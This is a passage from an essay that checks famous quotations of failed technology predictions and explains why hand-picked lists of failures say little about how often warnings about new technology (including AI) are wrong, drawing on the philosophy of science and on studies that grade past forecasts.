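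The Ken Olsen quotation is harder to judge. Olsen founded Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, and supposedly told a World Future Society convention in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, checked the source note in *The Experts Speak*. It cites a 1982 interview by Cerf and Navasky with David Ahl, and nothing from 1977. Ahl was not a neutral witness, because he had proposed that DEC sell personal computers while he worked there. He recalled that the plan died after Olsen told a committee much the same thing as in the quotation.

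Snopes, the fact-checking site, classes the quotation as a legend, arguing that Olsen was only rejecting a central computer that would run the whole house, switching the lights and planning the meals. He already had computers at home, and his wife played Scrabble on them. Snopes's reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is Olsen's own explanation in January 2000, after the remark had embarrassed him for years. Nobody has produced a text of the 1977 talk, so both the quotation and the claim that compilers took it out of context rest on memory.

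Two later finds are evidence against Olsen. In a post under the same title, O'Toole (2017) credited a correspondent with locating citations in *Creative Computing*, a magazine Ahl founded. O'Toole also found a passage from *Business Week*, apparently from 1983, in which Olsen predicts that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business". He had seen only a fragment of it in Google Books and asked others to verify it. If the quotation is accurate, Olsen did misjudge the personal computer, but not in the sentence that compilers have been quoting.

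John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, supposedly said in 1949 that computing had reached the limits of what was possible. Gizmodo's article gives a longer version, in which he adds that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in 5 years". The addition makes the remark a joke about mistaken predictions rather than an example of one. Gizmodo gives no source for the longer version either, so it is no better documented than the shorter one.

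*Time* magazine did print, on 25 February 1966, that remote shopping, "while entirely feasible, will flop". The sentence appeared in an enthusiastic survey of coming technology and reported the view of some unnamed sceptics among the futurists, who thought that women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. Gizmodo calls the quotation misleading, which is fair if a compiler presents it as the magazine's verdict on technology. But *Time* wrote that there were "fortunately" sceptics about remote shopping, so it at least partly shared their view, which proved wrong.

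Two of the failed predictions are easy to verify, and both come from *New York Times* editorials. On 9 October 1903, after a flying machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac, an editorial said that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working one in one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. On 13 January 1920, another editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in space. It claimed that the rocket would have nothing to push against, and suggested that Goddard lacked the physics taught in high schools. In fact, a rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards and needs no air to push on. The paper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

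### The railway warnings

All the quotations so far express doubts, so it matters little to the argument about AI risk whether Watson or Duell said what people claim. The railway stories matter more because educated people supposedly warned of physical harm, and their warnings sound absurd now.

Dionysius Lardner (1793–1859) was an Irish writer on science and a professor in London. He is quoted as ruling out fast rail travel because passengers, "unable to breathe, would die of asphyxia". The quotation was already circulating without a source in *Quotes* (Krickenbarger-Oliver, 1991), a message sent over an early computer network. Hooniverse, a website for car enthusiasts, says there is no record of Lardner holding this opinion. Hooniverse is not an authority on Victorian science, but the compilers do not give the page reference that would prove it wrong. Legends of America's *Railroad Quips,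 Quotes & Jokes* describes Lardner as a US journalist and short-story writer who lived from 1842 to 1914. That is a description of Ambrose Bierce, whom the same page quotes a few lines earlier.

Such a remark was easy to attribute to Lardner because he had made technical objections to a railway built by Isambard Kingdom Brunel while he was advising a rival company. According to Hooniverse, Brunel refuted them all. In another story, Lardner proved that no steamer could cross the Atlantic. *Scientific Men Misrepresented*, a nineteenth-century article in Scientific American, covers this story among others, and its title describes them as misrepresentations.

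Some people may have feared suffocation all the same. Felton (2021), in *People Once Believed That Women's Uteruses Would Fly Out On Speeding Trains*, quotes a passage from the medical journal *The Lancet* about early worries that travelling at twenty miles an hour would endanger breathing and that engine fumes would suffocate passengers in long tunnels. The passage is a later, mocking recollection, so it is weak evidence of how many people shared these worries. The worry about tunnels was more sensible than the one about speed, since coal smoke in an enclosed space is dangerous.

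In the Bavarian story, a royal medical board called for a ban on steam travel in an official document around 1835, when Germany's first steam railway opened between Nuremberg and Fürth. The board is said to have warned that rapid motion would give passengers a mental illness, "delirium furiosum", and that just seeing a passing train could give it to bystanders. It is also said to have asked the state to at least put up six-foot fences along the track if it would not ban trains.

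Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, describes historians' search for the report. The piece turns into satire halfway through, but its opening pages give references. The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke was the first to cite the report, to ridicule the southern German states, and later historians cited him or one another. The German historian Franz Feldhaus doubted its authenticity as early as 1920. Repeated searches of the Bavarian archives did not find it, and the transport archive in Nuremberg concluded that it had never existed. A book for the railway's anniversary suggested that the story began with a barber and "second class healer" who ranted that steam and speed would make people ill.

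The historian Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, also considers the medical report a legend, and turns to opinions that Bavarian experts did write, which the Bavarian Academy of Sciences has kept for two centuries. They concern a railway system with horses instead of steam engines, which the engineer Joseph von Baader applied to patent in 1815. One of the Academy's three reviewers granted that the invention worked but thought it would suit only certain districts. Another wanted to encourage the idea. The third, Julius Konrad von Yelin, listed mechanical defects and complained about the cost, which nobody had asked him to assess.

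Baader got his patent, and in 1825 the state gave him 8,000 guilders for a full-size test track about 250 metres long in the park of Nymphenburg palace. Three commissions inspected it. The Academy's commission gave it "full applause" but declined to say whether it would work on a large scale. The officials from the government departments, whose verdict carried more weight, judged that railways could make a profit only in special cases. King Ludwig I preferred canals anyway. Bavaria's experts did get railways badly wrong, but in the surviving documents their mistake was to doubt that railways would make money. No document supports the warning about madness, which is the part people quote.

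The legend has persisted since Joerges's article explained why nobody can find the original report. Gizmodo Australia presents the report as a real study and quotes the passage in the same English words that Joerges used.

The claim about wombs has even less evidence behind it. Felton traces it to the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that people had expected women's uteruses to fly out of their bodies at fifty miles an hour. Felton could not find that speed in any older source, though the article's headline still states the belief as fact. Felton did find a physician's warning in the *New England Medical Gazette* that a woman who set out by sea or rail the day before her period might miss it, suffer more than usual and eventually develop a displaced womb. The warning was mistaken, but it was about the timing of long journeys, by ship as well as by train.

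Historians do not doubt that railways frightened people. Harrington, in *The Neuroses of the Railway*, writes that they "inspired deep anxieties and provoked strong opposition" from the start, on medical, social and environmental grounds. The lists seldom mention the best-documented medical alarm. In the 1860s the surgeon John Erichsen argued that railway accidents could injure the spinal cord in ways that no examination would reveal, which became known as "railway spine". According to Hektoen International (2026), nobody could prove him wrong, because doctors could not examine a living patient's spinal cord, and American courts cited his book in compensation cases. In 1885 Herbert Page, a surgeon employed by a railway company, replied that fear alone could produce the symptoms. His employer stood to save money if he was right. Both men took the illness seriously but disagreed about its cause.

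### Why the false ones spread

Sass thought the cause was simply that copying is "easier than checking the facts". A USENIX conference slide, *Who said that?*, lists the Watson, Olsen, Gates and Duell lines, each with a name and a year that make it look researched, and anyone who borrows the slide takes all four. Scholars made the same mistake with the Bavarian report, but more slowly. Each cited a respectable predecessor, and after enough citations the report seemed well attested, although every citation led back to the same missing document.

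People copy these lines in particular partly because they are funny, not just out of laziness. A blunder is funnier when the speaker should have known better, so the speaker tends to rise in rank as a story is retold. In the 1883 version of one story, an anonymous examiner takes up portrait painting. In the 1957 version, a director advises Congress, and by 1984 a named commissioner is writing to the president. Snopes suggests that such stories also comfort people by bringing the famous down to everyone else's level and making success look like luck. TechRadar's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home* ran Olsen's remark as a quote of the day and called it "a seemingly stunning miscalculation".

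The people who told the story also usually had a use for it. The preacher in 1920 wanted children to believe that there was always something new to discover, and the advertising columnist in 1939 wanted readers to expect better products. People who fear technology have used false quotations too. Albert Einstein supposedly dreaded the day when technology would surpass human interaction and leave "a generation of idiots". Gizmodo's article calls the line an altered version of one from the 1995 film *Powder*, and mentions a college president who had quoted it to criticize social media.

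### What this does to the argument

The errors mostly make the people quoted look more foolish than they were. A compiler who looks for foolish remarks without checking them will keep the invented ones, which are often the most foolish, and cut the second halves that make real ones sensible. An entry without a dated source therefore deserves little weight, even if a book or slide presents it confidently. The three railway warnings deserve even less, since they would have been the most relevant to AI.

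False quotations still weaken the case against AI risk only slightly. If a fifth of the entries in the revised *Experts Speak* were false, about 1,600 would remain. Pessimists Archive is less likely than the joke books to contain false quotations, because it reproduces the original clippings. A clipping proves that a newspaper printed a warning, though not that many people agreed with it. Some failed warnings, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine, also have a named author and a text that anyone can consult.

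If anything, losing the invented quotations hurts people who worry about AI, but they can quote Hartree or the *New York Times* just as well as Watson or Duell. Pointing out that Duell never said the line attributed to him would also be a poor reply to Andreessen or Lewis, since their arguments do not depend on him. Better examples can support the first step of the argument. The problem is the second step, which treats the failures on the list as typical.

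## What can a list of hand-picked failures show?

A list made up only of failed predictions shows almost nothing about how often predictions fail, even if every quotation on it is genuine. Someone could compile such a list whether most predictions were wrong or most were right, as long as there were enough wrong ones to fill it.

### Ten thousand warnings

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it gives no reason to change one's mind. If someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and then sees evidence that favours one of them by 9 to 1, they should become 90 per cent sure of that hypothesis.

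Suppose there are 10,000 recorded warnings about new technology, and a reader doesn't know whether 90 per cent or 30 per cent of them were false. Someone compiling a book of 50 false warnings could easily find them whether there were 9,000 to choose from or 3,000. The book is almost certain to be possible in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before reading the book should still think so afterwards.

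Suppose instead that ten of the 10,000 warnings are drawn at random, and nine are false. Each false warning is three times as probable if the false share is 90 per cent as it is if the share is 30 per cent (0.9 divided by 0.3). The one sound warning is one-seventh as probable (0.1 against 0.7). Together, the ten draws favour the 90 per cent share by a factor of about 2,800 (three to the ninth power, divided by seven). A reader who began at even odds would now be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the share is 90 per cent, whereas the 50 hand-picked warnings had no effect.

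| What the reader sees | Probability if 90% were false | Probability if 30% were false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hand-picked failures | About 100% | About 100% | About 1 |
| 10 drawn at random, 9 of them false | 39% | 0.014% | 2,800 to 1 for the 90% figure |
| 10 drawn at random, 3 of them false | 0.0009% | 27% | 30,000 to 1 for the 30% figure |

The random draw is informative because it could have come out differently. A list of failures can't support the higher figure, because it couldn't have supported the lower one even if that were correct.

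The book does show that at least fifty of the 10,000 warnings were false, which is 0.5 per cent. *The Experts Speak* has a couple of thousand entries, so it sets a higher minimum for experts' mistakes, but nobody knows how many predictions experts have made altogether.

### Alexander's cardiologists

Long lists still persuade people. Scott Alexander's earlier Slate Star Codex essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with dozens of news stories about cardiologists. Some had performed hundreds of unnecessary operations for money, others had sexually harassed colleagues, and one on Long Island had hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admits that, as far as he knows, cardiologists are as ethical as anyone else. He chose the profession more or less at random, after a cardiologist yelled at him for calling late at night about a patient.

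The title comes from the "Chinese robber fallacy", Alyssa Vance's name for using a problem that all groups have to attack one group. There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, someone who dislikes the Chinese can give a million true examples. Reciting them all, one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day, would take nearly eight months (Alexander says four), and the audience would still not know whether Chinese people rob more than others do.

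Alexander also gives a real case from 2015. After heavy coverage of murdered police officers, 58 per cent of likely American voters said in a poll that there was a "war on police". Yet the number of officers shot dead that year was on course to be the lowest since 1887, except for 2013. The reported murders had happened, but viewers could not tell from them whether the rate was rising or falling.

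Lists of failed warnings invite exactly Vance's fallacy, because they present a weakness of all forecasters as a weakness of the people who warn. Forecasters who predict that all will be well also make mistakes, as Irving Fisher did about the stock market in October 1929. To hold the failures against people who warn in particular, someone would have to show that warnings fail more often than reassurances do.

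### Where the correct predictions go

Before the compiler of a list chooses which predictions to include, the predictions have already been filtered by what people wrote down and then by what people remember.

Most predictions never reach print. A doctor who thought bicycles were dangerous had a reason to write to a newspaper, while one who expected them to be harmless had little reason to. Editors also like strong claims from eminent people, so cautious remarks by obscure people are less likely to survive. Alarming predictions are therefore more likely to be recorded than calm ones, but this selection doesn't necessarily favour false alarms over true ones.

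People repeat the predictions that are funny, and a wrong prediction gets funnier the more completely events refute it. Correct predictions come to seem obvious. If someone wrote in 1900 that motor cars would kill many pedestrians, they were right, but nobody would bother to quote them now. Sound doubts about a product are forgotten even more thoroughly, because the product is forgotten too. Many people doubted that viewers would want to wear special glasses to watch television at home, and manufacturers gave up on 3D sets. A collection of those doubts would find few buyers, because the joke in a book of failed predictions depends on readers knowing and using the thing that somebody said would fail.

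The compiler then leaves out any correct predictions that remain. Readers who found a sensible prediction had no reason to send it to David Langford.

A random sample of clippings from Pessimists Archive would still contain only clippings that Louis Anslow chose. Sampling old newspapers at random would avoid his choices but not those of the newspapers' editors. The newspaper sample would probably give a fair idea of which printed warnings came true and an exaggerated idea of how frightened people were.

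### Three heads in ten flips

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* uses that name for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and adds that it can still be useful "if considered with care". Eliezer Yudkowsky explained what the care consists of in an essay now on another website, Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*

Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

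If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing how they landed, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is only 6 per cent. But if the speaker wants the coin to look biased towards heads and will mention three heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is about 59 per cent, not much more than before the report.

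A compiler of failed predictions chooses in this last way, and the resulting list is even weaker evidence than the report of coin flips. That report is some evidence about the coin only because a coin that favours tails has a 30 per cent chance of producing fewer than three heads in ten flips, in which case the speaker would not have three to report. The compiler of a 50-item book has at least 3,000 false warnings to choose from, so there is no risk of having too few.

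Yudkowsky also warned against dismissing every unwelcome fact on the grounds that an opponent selected it. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to suppose that further favourable facts are being kept from them, so they have to face the unwelcome ones. People who worry about AI can't dismiss Paul Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine just because a hostile writer brought it up. Its relevance depends on how closely the case resembles AI.

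### The same dispute in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have been arguing since 1981 about a list of failures that works in much the same way. Scientific realists believe that a very successful theory is probably at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reprints it. The list includes phlogiston, which chemists believed burning things gave off; caloric, a fluid they identified with heat; and the ether, through which physicists thought light travelled. Laudan said that for every successful past theory whose central terms still refer to something real, "one could find half a dozen" whose terms do not. Many philosophers conclude from this that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

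People had argued over such lists before. In Paris in 1895, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt, and Leo Tolstoy had already predicted that future generations would view some of its learning as his own age viewed medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet answered with a list of successes. The most striking was the isolation of haemoglobin, which chemists had achieved within forty years of two scientists writing, in 1823, that they were almost certain nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood. Brunetière and Richet chose from the same history, and each found examples to support his view.

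The obvious criticism of Laudan is that he hand-picked his examples. In 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi sampled at random instead, finding 124 uses of the word "theory" in four Oxford reference works and drawing 40 of them with a random number generator. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of these theories and were still debating roughly 12 per cent. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016), Mizrahi drew 40 from a larger pool of 1,046 entries and found 32 accepted ideas, three abandoned ones (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and five in dispute.

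Brad Wray, who defends the pessimistic argument, called a sample of 40 preliminary. But if scientists had abandoned six in every seven entries in those books, a random 40 would have contained about 34 failures, not three or six. The choice of books is a bigger weakness than the sample size, as the philosophy blog Obscure and Confused pointed out in *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015). Three of the four reference works describe present-day science, so they probably leave out many discarded theories, and the newest theories have had the least time to fail. Mizrahi replies that the dictionaries include entries on phlogiston and caloric, but these are famous failures, and obscure ones are more likely to be missing.

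In another test, Mizrahi took 50 search results for "posit" and related words from life-science articles published since 1982, and counted 32 things that scientists currently believe in. Mizrahi noted that this was more than twice the 12 on Laudan's list. The comparison is flawed because Laudan chose the length of his list and had said that he could extend it indefinitely. Recent journals are also a poor place to look for ideas that scientists have abandoned, such as phlogiston.

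The philosopher Peter Lewis made a different criticism in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, arguing that Laudan's conclusion would not follow even if his historical examples were accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an illustration. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 theories are true, that all 20 succeed, and that 5 per cent of the 980 false theories succeed by luck. Then 49 of the 69 successful theories are false, even though success is a good test that 95 per cent of false theories fail. The record is bad because so few theories were true in the first place. It is a base-rate error to infer from that record that success is no guide to truth. People make the same error when they assume that a positive result on a fairly accurate test for a rare disease means the patient probably has it.

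A large number of false warnings about technology doesn't show that such warnings are uninformative. If grave dangers are rare, most warnings can be false even when people are quite good at telling which technologies are dangerous.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, found the fallacy on both sides of the debate over scientific realism. Realists argue that the best theories are too successful to be false, but this inference also depends on what share of the candidate theories were true to begin with, which nobody knows. Lewis had suggested that only "a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful" could settle what the history of science supports. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could carry it out, because there is no neutral way to count theories. They ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics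 there were. Warnings raise the same problem. If twenty newspapers reprinted one doctor's letter about bicycles, a researcher could count it as one warning or twenty, and that choice could halve or double the failure rate.

### What Laudan's defenders reply

Laudan's defenders deny that he was estimating a rate at all. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, presents the argument as a chain that begins by granting what the realist believes:

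1. Success is a reliable sign that a theory is true.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they conflict with today's.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable sign of truth after all.

Lewis would say that step 5 still doesn't follow, because even a reliable test can produce many false positives when most of the candidates are false. Saatsi answers that Lewis has to assume an enormous pool of past theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and that nobody can say what belongs in it. It might contain only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals.

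Someone defending a failed-prediction list could borrow Saatsi's approach and say that the list is meant only to show that alarm doesn't reliably indicate danger, not to measure how often warnings fail. That defense returns to the argument that alarm is too common to be informative, which gives no reason to think AI is safe. Saatsi notes a similar limit to Laudan's conclusion, which would hold even if all of today's theories were likely to be true.

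Another exchange concerns whether the present is special. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5 per cent of all scientific work ever done. Most theories from the last 50 to 80 years have survived. Wray replied that a scientist in 1950 could have said the same about the theories of the previous 60 years, as could a scientist in 1890, and that both would have been wrong. People who say that AI is unlike any earlier technology can expect this reply, because people who feared earlier technologies could also say that theirs was new.

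The Stanford Encyclopedia replies to Wray that scientists in different periods can make the same claim with very different justification. Einstein's theory of gravity is less likely to be overturned than the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy were, because the evidence for it is much better. Anyone who wants to know whether atoms exist should look at the experiments on atoms, as Magnus and Callender recommend, rather than at the average record of science. Similarly, the argument that "this time is different" can be judged only once someone says what the difference is and gives evidence for it.

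Saatsi's paper also discusses a fallacy that applies to failed predictions better than it does to Laudan. The philosopher Marc Lange imagined a company board with ten seats that had changed its membership 240 times in ten years. A new member might expect most of the board to be gone within a year. But nine of the ten members could have been there throughout, if all 240 changes were to the remaining seat. A list of failed predictions can be repetitive in the same way. Students of the Great Pyramid expected the world to end in nine different years, which makes nine entries, but these are all failures of one method and are little evidence about forecasters who use another. A reader should ask how many separate people and methods the entries come from before counting them.

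### When a list carries weight

One genuine failed prediction is enough to refute the claim that warnings of a certain kind are never wrong, so the other 49 in a list of 50 add nothing to the refutation. But a few exceptions don't refute most general statements. Mizrahi compares the link between success and truth to the link between being a bird and flying, which holds in general even though kiwis can't fly.

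A list is more useful in practice against an argument that rests only on experts' alarm. If earlier scientists of similar standing were just as alarmed about something in their own field, and nothing happened, it is fair to ask today's experts for their reasons. One or two closely matching cases are better grounds for asking than many loosely matching ones. Once the experts have given their reasons, the list has no further use, as in the coffee example.

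The most informative kind of list comes from an exhaustive search. If a compiler checked all 10,000 warnings and recorded every false one, the length of the list, 9,000 entries or 3,000, would show whether most warnings were false. An incomplete search could also help if readers knew how thorough it was. A compiler who found one in every hundred of the false warnings would list about 90 if 9,000 were false and about 30 if 3,000 were. Readers cannot make this calculation for the lists in circulation, because the compilers do not report how many predictions they looked at or how many they rejected for being right.

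Readers also learn something when the compiler of a list runs out of examples. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond, who says only true things but leaves out whatever would hurt the sale. In the comments on the original post, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's confidence should rise slowly as the salesman lists promising signs, then drop suddenly when he stops, because the listener then knows that there are no more. Another commenter added that poor arguments are informative even before the salesman stops, since people usually begin with their best.

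Someone determined to argue against AI risk might search the archives for failed warnings that closely resemble warnings about AI. If they find only warnings about bicycles and novels, that is some evidence that close matches are rare. But this might just be because few people have ever given such a warning, right or wrong, in which case history provides little evidence about AI in either direction.

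A list can also be useful without any counting, as a collection of ways that predictions go wrong. If a critic identifies the mistake behind an old warning, such as extending a trend while ignoring how people would respond to it, others can check whether a forecast about AI makes the same mistake. One well-understood failure is enough for this, but they have to examine the AI forecast itself, and it may not contain the mistake.

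### Lists of warnings that came true

People who worry about AI have their own lists, such as the one Scott Alexander gave in answer to the coffee example, and these have the same defect. Of the 10,000 imaginary warnings, 1,000 would be sound if 90 per cent were false, and 7,000 if 30 per cent were false. Someone could fill a book with 50 sound warnings in either case, so the likelihood ratio would again be about 1.

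The filters on stories of ignored warnings that proved correct are different but at least as strong. When a bridge collapses, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, and reporters interview the engineer nobody listened to. Nobody looks for the engineers who predicted the collapse of a bridge that has stood for fifty years. An ignored expert who turns out to be right also makes as good a story as a pompous one who turns out to be wrong. A person who reads only about disasters will conclude that there is always a warning and that it is usually correct.

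A list of well-founded warnings can refute people who say, as James Lewis did, that the earlier panics were all mistaken, but it does not show that panics are usually justified.

Combining a list of false warnings with a list of sound ones does not show how often warnings are sound. Yudkowsky thought that hearing two opposed arguers could be almost as good as having one honest inquirer, because each side has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. This works for deciding which of two boxes holds a diamond, where each relevant fact can be weighed, but not for finding a rate. If one compiler collects 50 false warnings and a rival collects 50 sound ones, it does not follow that half of all warnings are sound, because the compilers decided when to stop. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky's inquirer writes down all the distinguishing signs of both boxes before working out a probability. The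 equivalent for predictions is to decide which ones to count before finding out how they turned out.

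## How accurate are technology forecasts when the correct ones are counted too?

Several people have graded large collections of old forecasts, counting the correct ones as well as the failures, and they usually find that a third to a half came true. The strictest grader, who looked at a few famous futurists, found that at most one in ten did. That lower figure is about what a reader of *The Experts Speak* would expect, so the result depends heavily on how people choose and grade the forecasts.

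### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at those who are famous for having been right. Holden Karnofsky took up the challenge in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction. Arb scored only the predictions they had made in essays, interviews and other nonfiction.

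Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and used software and manual searches to find predictions in them. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend pointing to it). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky then counted the predictions with a time span of at least 30 years.

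| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear ones | Share right, counting the unclear ones as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

(In his text, Karnofsky puts Heinlein "closer to 35%".)

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read passages from books on their telephone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but in 1949 he had predicted robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another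 that people would still be looking for a cure.

The three differ more clearly on difficult predictions than in their totals. Excluding unclear cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Heinlein's successes included the prediction that nobody would travel through time.

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers could be called "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He thought today's AI forecasts deserved more trust than theirs because today's forecasters survey experts, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities, whereas the three writers mostly made offhand guesses. He may be right, but more effort doesn't guarantee more accurate forecasts, and the professional futurists of the 1960s also worked hard.

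### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on five years of work at Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright checked all 100 in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

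*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each one on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 per cent were. The four best included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst included human hibernation, which appeared twice, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

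Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that for each innovation someone responsible could be found to argue that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. They must have thought the first hundred innovations more than 83 per cent likely, because they described a second list of 25 "less likely" ones as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which allows odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour. Muehlhauser had considered whether they meant something weaker, since they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. In quiz experiments, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to harder questions are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, a far smaller error than Kahn and Wiener's.

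Albright concluded that forecasters should look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, where falling costs and growing capabilities reinforce each other, most notably in computing. The economist John Kay reviewed the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He observed that anyone who had assumed in 1966 that materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would keep changing at the same pace would have expected far more change than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

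An older study, George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), covered a wider range of forecasters. Wise compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, which weakens the case for treating "nothing much will happen" as the safe assumption. However, people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves. This result favours the sceptics, since AI risk is a claim about effects.

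### From 86 per cent to 7 per cent

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made so many predictions for specific dates that several people have graded them. He told Fortune (2017) that 86 per cent of his 147 predictions about 2009 were correct, and 78 per cent "exactly to the year". When asked for one he got wrong, he named self-driving cars.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Of nine volunteers' ratings, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". For a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. In a follow-up on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and 52 per cent of their ratings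 were "false", not counting "weakly false". The statement they rated truest was that there would still be a human underclass, and they agreed unanimously that he was wrong about five statements, mostly on virtual reality.

The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil more strictly than any of them. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had repeated the 86 per cent figure and linked to a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked that list and counted 4 correct out of 59, or 7 per cent.

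| Who graded Kurzweil | What they graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| The Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59 predictions for various dates | 7% |

Luu set out to grade everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough. Luu could not score most of them because their predictions were too vague, too far ahead or too few. The architect Buckminster Fuller, for instance, expected people to travel by radio because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. Apart from Kurzweil, only two received a percentage. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent on *Futurewise*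 (1998). Luu read predictions as written and left out those saying only that something "may" happen, since no outcome could refute them.

For contrast, Luu looked at people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu picked these two from memory because they had done well, and warned that this could bias the comparison. Caplan's record is perfect because he mostly bets against other people's wild claims. As Luu pointed out, someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is a good reason to be wary of bold claims, but his method cannot identify the rare one that is true.

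Luu also objected to some of the entries scored "unambiguously right" in Arb's spreadsheet. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport duller, which contained no prediction. Another said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Luu thought that Karnofsky should not have used loose predictions as evidence for the reliability of precise modern ones. Luu would also count near misses as misses, but found that the three writers still scored significantly higher than the futurists under that stricter standard.

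Luu also objects that Karnofsky treated the share of all ratings in the 2019 follow-up as if it were the share of predictions. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105, or 3 per cent, rounded to "true". The correction is fair, but averaging pulls scores at both ends towards the middle. By the same method only 32 statements, or 30 per cent, rounded to "false", although more than half of the ratings were "false". The 3 per cent figure therefore makes Kurzweil look less accurate than the individual ratings do.

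### Why the scores disagree

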